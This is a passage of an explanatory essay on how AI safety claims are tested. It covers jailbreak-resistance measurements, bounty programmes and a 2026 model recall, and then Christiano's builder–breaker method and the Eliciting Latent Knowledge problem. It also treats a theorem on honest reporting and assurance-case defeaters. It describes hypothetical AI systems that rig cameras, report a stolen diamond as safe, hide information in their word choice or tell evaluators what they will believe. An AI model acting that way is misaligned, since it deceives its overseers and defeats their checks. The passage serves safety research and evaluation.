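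Anthropic argued further that jailbreaks make the model less useful. It scored answers by how many relevant details they contained. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and an unguarded model's answers averaged 7.0. Anthropic calls the unguarded scores "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers did slightly better (4.8 against 4.4). It concedes that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, which probably explains much of the gap. The UK institute, whose testers had more reason to keep going, reports that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

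Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than the ones it had tested, and these had to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be easier to beat. When Anthropic checked this using attacks collected in a bounty programme, the new version blocked 98.3 per cent of them, compared with 93.1 per cent for a version that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack. This is good evidence about known attacks. To look for new ones, Anthropic ran another bounty programme before launching Claude Opus 4. It found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it can fix. The programme continued after the launch, with rewards of up to $26,000.

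### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures a safeguard by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for one model, where a publicly known method was enough, and more than seven hours for the other, which required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

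These times apply to one kind of misuse on one system. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, reports that the model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse took about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A developer who quotes the best figure for a model therefore has to say which subject it concerns. The institute also found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards.

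By 2026, some developers' models were much harder to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. In May, the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

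A determined amateur could spend six hours and $14,000 on an attack, but may lack the skill to carry it out. To judge whether these requirements are enough of a barrier, a developer needs to know how many people would spend that much time and money.

### From hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows in four steps how a hypothetical developer could use red-team results to argue that its model, with safeguards, adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm per year. The threat class consists of novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

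1. **Measure the effort.** Threat experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid attackers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each attacker has obtained after each hour. A separate team measures how long it takes to get back in after a ban, and the developer adds that time. The result is E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.
2. **Estimate who would persist.** Experts estimate a, the number of serious attempts per year, and f(t), the distribution of the time t that people are willing to put into an attempt.
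3. **Estimate their chance of success.** The experts also estimate p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, both without the model and with an unguarded version. If an attacker makes Q requests per week, r requests take r/Q weeks with the unguarded model and r/Q + E(r) weeks with the guarded one. So p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q). The attacker makes the same progress, only later.
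4. **Convert this into harm.** If D is the expected damage from one success, the yearly risk is R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. The harm added by the model is R with the guarded model minus R without any model.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success if it lasts long enough and no chance otherwise.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
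|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 30 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Guarded model | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Unguarded model | 10 | 40 | 2.0 |

The unguarded model adds 1.9 successful attacks a year and the guarded one adds 0.3. If the threshold is 0.5, the developer may release the guarded model. But if 20 attempts rather than eight last for 20 weeks, the guarded model adds 0.9 and exceeds the threshold, although the red team's results are the same.

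That makes the second step the weakest. A developer can hire people to attack a safeguard and time them, but it cannot measure how long would-be mass murderers would try before giving up. In the example safety case, the only evidence for these numbers is expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. They think a developer can deal with this by choosing pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would burden companies with false alarms. Anthropic declined to give a number for much the same reason. The calculation is still worth doing, because a reviewer can see from it which guess the conclusion depends on.

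### When somebody shares the method

All these measurements are of the effort needed to find a jailbreak, but using one that somebody else has found may take minutes. If a skilled hobbyist spends 50 hours on a universal jailbreak and posts it online for fun, E(r) falls to almost nothing for every novice who reads the post. So even though the safety case was written for novice attackers, the safeguards have to withstand the most skilled person willing to publish a jailbreak.

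Clymer and colleagues accept this but reply that the developer has time to react. The red team keeps working after release, searches the internet for jailbreaks and may buy them on black markets. When the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, at worst, to restrict access to the model. To test whether a month is short enough, they simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold, because the attackers still had weeks or months of work to do. If the month for repairs starts when the developer notices the jailbreak, the developer has two months to notice it.

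The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt or when they start. This seems too favourable, since a well-publicised jailbreak could attract people whom the safeguards had put off. Clymer and colleagues also say their argument is hard to make where a few requests could do great harm. They leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

There is some evidence that developers can repair a safeguard quickly. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, had an AI model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. It also wrongly blocked 21.5 per cent of one set of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9 per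 cent. The later attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise as the earlier ones, so they probably resembled them more than a new attack would. Anthropic expects that some attacks will require new kinds of defence, which could take weeks or months.

On this basis, Anthropic came close to stating how much failure it would allow. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. An attacker whose project needs months of guidance would keep being interrupted if those days were scattered, but might be able to finish it in one unbroken stretch of 73 days. Anthropic's estimate does not distinguish between these cases. An attacker could also ask everything on a single day when a jailbreak was available and save the answers.

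A jailbreak that its finder keeps secret is harder to fix. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find one well before the bounty hunters and everyone who publishes jailbreaks, or to buy one that no other buyer reported. It watches black markets partly to learn whether a universal jailbreak sells for more than the bounty pays. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a developer can't fix jailbreaks in a model whose weights anyone can download, because it no longer controls the copies. But the institute thinks strong safeguards on the best models are useful even if they only delay misuse, since governments and defenders can prepare in the meantime.

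### The recall of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over one narrow jailbreak took a leading model off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the American government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic, which could not check its users' nationality, shut it down for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them.

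Anthropic did not deny that someone had got past a safeguard, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that this mattered little, because testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours and other public models could find the same flaws. It said that recalling models over a finding like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. If Anthropic understood the government's reason correctly, the government was applying something like the counterexample standard to a model for which Anthropic had only ever made a relative claim.

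The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the account of the affair comes largely from Anthropic.

The universal-jailbreak criterion fits cyberattacks less well than biological weapons, because a hacker may need only one answer if it reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that allows for this. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can get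 hold of it. A method that is already public gets the highest score for ease of access, so sharing a jailbreak can raise its rating. Reviewers may also raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough.

A common scale could also help settle what counts as a successful attack. In the same month, a well-known hacker announced that he had jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. The draft scale would at least give outsiders a published score to argue about, although the score would depend on what other tools can do at the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that reveals a famous software flaw is serious in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw, but rates zero today, when every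 scanner detects the flaw.

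## Why do some researchers reject any proposal that has a counterexample?

Some alignment researchers reject a proposed training method as soon as somebody describes one plausible way for it to fail. By contrast, a company can tolerate occasional failures in a misuse safeguard because it can often repair the safeguard before an attacker completes an attack. The researchers are testing the claim that the method will not produce a model that deceives its developers, whatever the model learns. Paul Christiano described this way of testing proposals in 2021, and he applies it to ideas before anyone has trained a model with them.

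### Christiano's method

Christiano alternates between thinking of a training algorithm that might work and trying to tell a story in which it goes badly wrong. If the story holds up, he changes the algorithm or looks for another. In some stories the model is "egregiously misaligned", meaning it strategically deceives people and resists correction. In others the method is uncompetitive, meaning it is so much more expensive or less capable than an unsafe alternative that developers would choose the alternative.

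A failure story only has to be plausible, even if it is unlikely. Christiano treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he calls a pretty low bar. He considers a story plausible if there is some way to fill in all its details without contradicting what he knows about the world. He can't fill in every detail, so he adds them until he finds a contradiction or is convinced he won't find one. If the story is just "the algorithm fails and kills everyone", he first asks what kind of model the training produced, and why that model did well in training but became dangerous later. Then he checks whether training would have favoured another model that scores better or is easier to learn.

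One of Christiano's own stories turned out to be inconsistent, but he was able to repair it. It concerned imitative generalisation, a proposal in which people search for a model of the world that they can understand and that also predicts the data well. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. People who adopted its model could predict what a camera would show, but they could not tell whether someone had hacked the camera. The story was inconsistent because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He then supposed that the AI used a rougher model that was still alien to humans. The same problem arose without the contradiction, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

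He also allows himself to add an assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it. The assumptions H in a security claim exclude cases in the same way, so even this standard covers the worst case only among those where the stated assumptions hold.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that he could apply the method. He thought one could always say "you can't control what the model learns, so in some new situation it does something terrible". Christiano replied that a story has to describe how the terrible thing happens, but he agreed that deciding when a story is concrete enough takes judgment. Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether a proposal has a counterexample.

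### The guarded diamond

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has worked through one problem in this way at length. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It works in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
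2. People judge some of the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief in and feed the camera a false picture. Both videos would show a diamond on its pedestal, but to predict the second one correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report facts like the tampering.

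Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They want training to produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has worked out, but training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If asked whether the diamond is in the room, the two would answer as follows.

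| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after rigging the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

A system that relied on the human simulator would still have a reason to choose plans that rig the camera.

ARC accepts very unlikely counterexamples, but the failure must be clear. The model must be able to interpret the question and have the information to answer it correctly, yet give an answer that is unambiguously wrong. A wrong answer about whether a diamond has left the building qualifies, but a disputed answer about whether a borderline event counts as "tampering" does not.

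### Two rounds between builder and breaker

ARC describes its research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a case in which it fails. The builder can then argue that the case is impossible or ask for more detail. If the case still seems possible, the builder needs a new method.

To make the cases concrete, the breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which probabilities link each variable to those it depends on. People reason with a different net. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has one for whether the diamond is "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The human simulator takes only the actions and the videos from the predictor and does the rest of the reasoning with the person's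 net. Christiano and colleagues admit that no real model will reason this neatly, but they argue that a model could do so at least some of the time, and that a method for the worst case must not fail when it does.

In the opening round, the builder proposes to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hopes that it will answer harder ones honestly too. The breaker points out that the translator and the simulator give the same answers to the training questions, so the training data doesn't favour the translator. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

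The builder then proposes that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose there are 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label is correct, so training now penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer but not the translator.

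The breaker answers that training could produce a reporter that imitates a better observer, one who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter gets the operator's tricks right whenever the predictor models them correctly, so training doesn't favor the translator over it. Later the AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the most careful human observer would miss that attack, so the reporter outputs that the diamond is safe.

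In later rounds the builder tries to penalise the simulator for how it computes its answers. The translator should be able to answer as soon as the predictor works out that a robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator has to wait for the finished video. So the builder rewards early answers. The breaker then describes a robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe has not yet been determined. A reporter rewarded for answering early can answer "safe" at that point.

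Every method in the report had a counterexample. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case, partly because several of the penalties did make the simulator's task harder.

### What the prize-winners had to beat

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the role of the builder. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if ARC thought it overcame all the counterexamples published by then. Winning did not make a proposal a solution, and ARC published a new counterexample to each of the main winning ideas.

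One winning idea was to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. For example, a thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera in 1 second in one robbery, half a second in the next, then a quarter, and so on until the movement falls between two frames. The direct translator describes the last two robberies in almost the same way. The human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", so a penalty for sudden changes would catch it. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

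When awarding prizes, ARC also ranked failed proposals by how much the breaker had to assume to defeat them. Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could defeat the simplest versions by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought such hidden channels were almost always available, so it gave these proposals only an honourable mention. The better versions closed these channels, so the breaker had to assume that a reporter could efficiently hide information in its choice among possible worlds that fit the video. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption and gave those proposals a prize.

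### The impossibility result of 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the opening round of the game into a theorem. They model the situation as a causal influence diagram, a network of causes and effects with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. An agent's answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if y is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given what it observes (o):

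P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′, according to the agent's own model of the world.

An evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe, like ARC's human simulator. Let S be the set of conditions available for training. An agent is "robustly capable" on S if it earns the highest expected reward under every condition in S. The theorem then runs as follows:

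*Suppose that the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, and that the evaluator makes no mistakes under the conditions in S but makes some under at least one condition outside S. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.*

Within S, rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour exactly the same behaviour, so the evaluation simulator is robustly capable there. Outside S, the two rewards favour different behaviour. An indifferent strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S, including the simulator.

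Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address the mismatch of concepts that much of ARC's report is about. In their setup, the agent is never wrong about what it observes, each question is unambiguously about the value of one variable, and the reward depends only on things the developers can observe.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either, so the conclusion is close to the assumption. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. But if developers had good reason to think that their algorithm favours the honest agent among those that score equally well, for example because that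 agent is simpler, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. ARC's penalties were attempts to create such a preference. The theorem also gives no probability, and "may" could mean one chance in a billion. It confirms that perfect feedback in training cannot guarantee honesty by itself, but despite the paper's title, it does not show that ELK is impossible.

A companion theorem shows that the problem is worse if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, because every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an engineer marks an AI's judgements of 100 pieces of code and always overlooks the same kind of bug, which occurs in three of them. An agent that reports the truth scores 97, and one that predicts the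 engineer's verdicts scores 100. Random slips would not have this effect, because the agent could not predict them. The proof needs extra conditions, mainly that the agent's answer affects only its reward and that the best answers depend on the state of the environment.

Other researchers are looking for methods that work in practice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying reliability and telling the model how reliable each one is. At deployment, developers would ask the model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. ARC received similar ideas in 2022 and objected that a model might behave badly when told of a level of reliability that never occurred in training. This objection counts against the claim that the method always works, but it doesn't establish how often the method works. Researchers can measure that by testing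 the model on questions whose answers they know but the training evaluators did not.

### How suspicious is suspicious enough?

A reader of Christiano's description of his method suggested a scale of five attitudes, according to what it takes to satisfy a researcher.

| Attitude | The researcher is satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive | there is a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical-case | after a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome |
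| Worst-case | after a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | after a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | there is also an explicit argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely true |

The reader placed Christiano at "worst-case" and expected many AI companies to be naive in practice. Christiano answered that he did not see much difference between worst-case thinking and ordinary paranoia. Plausibility is a matter of degree, so a researcher can start with the most plausible failures and continue until even the most plausible one left is absurd. He regarded the security mindset as a later stopping point in the same process. After failing for a while to find a story in which the proposal fails, a researcher can try to argue that no such story is possible.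 Christiano expected experiments to replace theory more as a researcher goes further in this direction.

The phrase "security mindset" comes from computer security, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought it into alignment research. His *AI safety mindset* describes it as presuming that every idea, including one's own next idea, is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. A security engineer needs a design that withstands every attack, whereas a bridge engineer only needs to find one design that stands up. A long run of failed attacks is only evidence that the next one will fail too. Yudkowsky limits the attacks to those the opponents can think of, so his version of the claim also has a threat class, though a superhuman AI would make that class very large.

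Yudkowsky uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. Someone with the security mindset instead wants a short argument, from few assumptions, that rules out a whole class of attacks. For example, a website can keep adding protections around its password file, or it can store only hashes, the outputs of a function that is very hard to reverse. A thief who gets the file of hashes still has to guess the passwords. This defence works however the file is stolen, but it assumes that the function is hard to reverse and that users choose passwords that are hard to guess.

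It is better to rely on few assumptions because each one can be false. If an argument depends on ten independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is about 60 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for two. Adding parts to a system can also make it less secure. Yudkowsky's example is the Enigma machine, the German cipher device of the Second World War. Its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels for another round of scrambling. This meant that no letter was ever encrypted as itself, which helped the codebreakers greatly.

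### Does optimisation find the flaw?

Yudkowsky's main reason for applying this attitude to AI is that a powerful optimiser can have the same effect as an intelligent enemy. Suppose one plan in a million fools the vault's camera, and such plans score higher than any plan that doesn't. A system that considers ten plans will almost never find one, but a system that considers ten million has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of finding at least one, and will choose it. This happens because the scoring rule has a mistake in it, even if the system isn't hostile. The rarity of the failure under random conditions therefore offers little protection, as with an attacker who looks for a software flaw.

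The argument is strong for systems that search through plans, like the one in the vault. It is weaker when applied to what training produces, where critics object that the comparison with computer security does not hold. Christiano himself expressed doubts about the comparison in his exchange with Wei Dai. A later critic of the builder–breaker game conjectured that a model trained on ordinary text and human examples would not start out with a detailed understanding of its own training process. If developers then reward it for approaching a diamond, they may strengthen whatever it already uses to recognise diamonds. On this view, the model might never develop a goal of manipulating the feedback, so no part of it would search for flaws.

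A defender of the game replied that a large enough network will contain the beginnings of both tendencies, and that training has to distinguish between them. The critic objected that this argument would count against any training signal, even a perfect one. The defender thought the dispute depended on simplicity. If someone had a measure of simplicity that reliably ruled out models that tailor their behavior to their training process, he would consider the problem of deceptive models basically solved. He said nobody had found one, despite trying.

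The theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not show which of the two is right, because it assumes the ignorance about training that the critic hopes to remove. Experiments could remove some of that ignorance. But the two also disagreed about how far experiments on current models apply to much more capable ones, which is harder to test.

### One failure or a whole family?

Some researchers also hold this standard because a strange failure can reveal an ordinary mistake. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat every bug that crashes a program as a security flaw, however exotic, because it shows that the program can go outside the limits they set for it. Yudkowsky likewise treats a weird special case that breaks an alignment method as a sign that the method is wrong. If researchers patch only that case, they leave the underlying mistake in place.

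ELK gives this some support. It first uses the human simulator as an objection to training on easy questions, then uses slightly different versions of it against extra cameras, AI assistants and better evaluators. ARC could group about 90 per cent of the submissions to its competition by the counterexamples that defeat them. But this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the entrants had all read the same report, which taught them to think about the problem in ARC's terms.

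Some of the counterexamples are contrived. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a plan to detect hidden tampering by looking for similar sequences of actions that tamper visibly. Its counterexample is an AI that commits in advance to its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Changing any one action then leads to no tampering, so the search can't find a similar sequence that tampers visibly. ARC calls this example extreme and adds a more realistic one. It claims only that such failures are possible, without estimating their probability, and the builder has to show that they can't happen.

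The critic of the game thought that this burden of proof distorts research. If every speculative danger counts as real, researchers keep moving away from simple methods and end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning will not work instead of asking under what conditions it would. The defender answered that the rules already let the builder reply that a danger is unlikely, or run an experiment to find out, and that researchers can return to an abandoned idea when the alternatives look worse. The critic largely accepted this and said that his complaint was about how he had seen people play the game.

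Christiano defends simplified cases by saying that he has never seen an alignment method that works because a model is complicated. If a method fails for a model that reasons in a simple way, he doubts that it will succeed for a messy one, which probably does some of the same reasoning. This argument is persuasive for the human simulator, which requires only that a model can predict what people will say. It is much less persuasive for the device that cuts the power, because a method that misses only cases like this might still catch nearly all the tampering that occurs.

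### Failures that nobody can repair

Christiano and colleagues also care about the worst case because a method that works for human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and too little time to develop another. They think each counterexample to ELK corresponds to a scenario where an AI deliberately and permanently takes control away from people. Yudkowsky compares the task with NASA's, whose engineers face no intelligent enemy but have to get difficult things right the first time. SSH users, by contrast, could install a repaired version after the 2009 attack.

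Small risks matter more when failure is irreversible, because nobody gets to learn from the first failure. An aircraft maker that lost one model in a hundred to a design fault could correct the fault in the next model. If each new generation of AI systems carried an independent 1 per cent risk of irreversible disaster, the total risk over 50 generations would be about 39 per cent.

But this argument supports requiring a very low probability of failure. It does not show that one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. Suppose that one training method has a 30 per cent chance of producing a deceptive model and another has a 0.01 per cent chance. If someone can describe a plausible way for each to fail, the counterexample standard rejects both, even though the second is 3,000 times less likely to produce a deceptive model. Defenders of the standard can reply that nobody knows how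 to estimate such probabilities for systems that do not exist yet, and that researchers can at least recognise a method without known failures. This reply is fair for research on future systems, but it becomes weaker once a model exists and people can test it.

The standard may also be impossible to meet. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that meets it at 25 to 50 per cent. If he fails, he expects to learn which simple situations make alignment hard, which he considers a good consolation prize.

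### Dropping an idea and forbidding a deployment

When Christiano rules out an algorithm, he means that he will keep looking for a better one. He does not use this standard to decide which AI systems a company may release. He gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and only experimental work will matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to continue in parallel. Christiano and colleagues expect that the best practical attempt at ELK would use many of the ideas they had shown to fail in the worst case.

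Mistakes also do less harm in research. A researcher who wrongly drops an idea loses some time and can return to it. ARC can check many methods on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. A regulator who blocks a product because of one story about how it could fail may deprive people of something useful, or leave the market to a less careful company. When the American government suspended Claude Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak, it took a useful product away from every user.

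Surviving the search for counterexamples is not enough to justify deploying a method. Christiano does not expect a proof of safety. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments and some years in which people look for a plausible way the method could fail and find none, followed by a lot of practical work. Experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had imagined.

Whoever decides about a deployment can also decline it. The defender of the builder–breaker game compared the situation to that of someone with no training in bridge design who has to deliver a safe design within a day. The best answer is probably to deliver nothing. Declining works only if everyone else declines too, and ARC worries that someone will deploy such systems despite the risk, so it requires its methods to be competitive.

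Another reader of Christiano's post designs safety interlocks, features that make an AI system easier for its overseers to control. He conceded that one can always construct a highly unlikely story in which his design fails, and said he aimed to reduce certain risks to a residual level. He asked whether Christiano would accept the assumption that a particular kind of error is very rare. That assumption makes the claim a relative one, which experiments can test.

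Whether a counterexample refutes a claim depends on how strong the claim is. The human simulator refutes "training on easy questions always produces an honest reporter". But if tests show that the AI in charge cannot deceive the cameras without leaving traces that people notice, the human simulator does not by itself refute "this reporter will give honest answers about this warehouse for the next six months, with a probability of at least 99 per cent". In a safety case for the warehouse, the counterexample would be a defeater, which the developer would have to answer with evidence about that system.

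## What does a counterexample do to a safety case?

A counterexample is one kind of defeater in a safety case, and its effect depends on how the claim is worded. If somebody copies model weights during a test, this can refute one security claim, make a second less likely to be true, and remove part of the evidence for a third that may still be true. A reviewer has to work out which of these happened before deciding whether the system may stay in use.

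### Doubting the claim, the evidence or the inference

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), illustrate three kinds of defeater with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as Tweety being a penguin. An undermining defeater is a doubt about the evidence, such as that Tweety may be a bat. An undercutting defeater is a doubt about the step from evidence to claim, such as that Tweety may belong to a species of bird that flies but be too young to do so.

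Suppose an AI developer claims that its model cannot write working attacks on unknown software flaws. Its evidence is that the model solved none of 50 test tasks.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A customer produces an attack of this kind that the model wrote |
| Undermining | The evidence | A fault in the grading program marked correct solutions as wrong |
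| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Testers gave the model ten minutes per task, but an attacker can let it run for days |

Of these three, only the customer's example shows that the claim is false. If the grading program was faulty, the model may still be unable to write such attacks, but the developer has lost its reason for saying so. Usage of "undercutting" varies a little, and *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) applies the term to any weakness in the support for a claim, including too little evidence.

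### Confidence as the removal of doubts

In eliminative argumentation, developers gain confidence in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it and then eliminating them. Goodenough and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Francis Bacon. They write confidence as i|n, where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number eliminated.

Goodenough and colleagues consider a medical device whose keypad markings are supposed to be unambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguities, and the logs contain no user errors. They list six specific doubts about this evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old design or followed a poor procedure. The logs may be inaccurate, or they may cover too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions. In the example, the developers eliminate all but the last two doubts, so their confidence is 4|6, which is read as "four out of six" and is not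 a probability of two-thirds.

On this view, a successful test is worth nothing until someone says which doubt it removes. A failed attempt to break in through the login page may remove doubt about whether the page has a well-known flaw, but not about whether an employee could carry the weights out of the building.

The count's obvious weakness is that it treats all doubts alike. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method does not define how much confidence rises when a doubt is removed. A score of 9|10 is alarming if the remaining doubt is that any employee can export the weights. The count also rewards teams that stop looking for doubts, because each new one makes the score look worse until someone removes it. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as "absence of doubt", but a team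 can also lack doubts because it has failed to imagine what could go wrong. Goodenough and colleagues partly answer this by directing attention to the remaining doubts instead of the total.

They also concede that people can always raise further doubts. In practice, the search ends when nobody has a credible doubt left, much as ARC's builder and breaker stop when the breaker runs out of plausible failures. But developers can end it early. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) explains that the notation for these arguments includes a mark, "Assumed OK", for doubts whose resolution the writer considers obvious. A reviewer would benefit from reading those entries first.

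### How one doubt spreads upwards

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method has a stricter rule for unresolved doubts. It aims for an "indefeasible" case, in which the developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This doesn't require certainty, because some doubts may remain if somebody has examined and accepted them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) later described four perspectives on confidence: logical soundness, probability, challenge by critics and residual risk.

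An Assurance 2.0 case is a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe what happens when a reviewer attaches a doubt to any part of it. The software immediately marks that part as unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the top. Somebody then investigates, with one of three results:

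- **Refuted.** The doubt was a false alarm, and the claims regain their support.
- **Sustained.** The doubt was right, and the developers must change the argument and possibly the system.
- **Accepted.** The flaw is real but small enough to tolerate, and it stays in the case as a residual doubt.

The software marks a claim as false only if someone sustains a defeater that directly contradicts it. Any other sustained defeater leaves the claim unsupported until the developers repair the case.

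In its logic, the software treats an accepted residual risk as a doubt that turned out to be false. A case with ten accepted risks can therefore end in a top claim marked "true", just as a case with ten refuted doubts can. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the conclusion alone, so it has to come with the list of residual doubts and the reasons for accepting each.

### Two doubts about a cyberattack case

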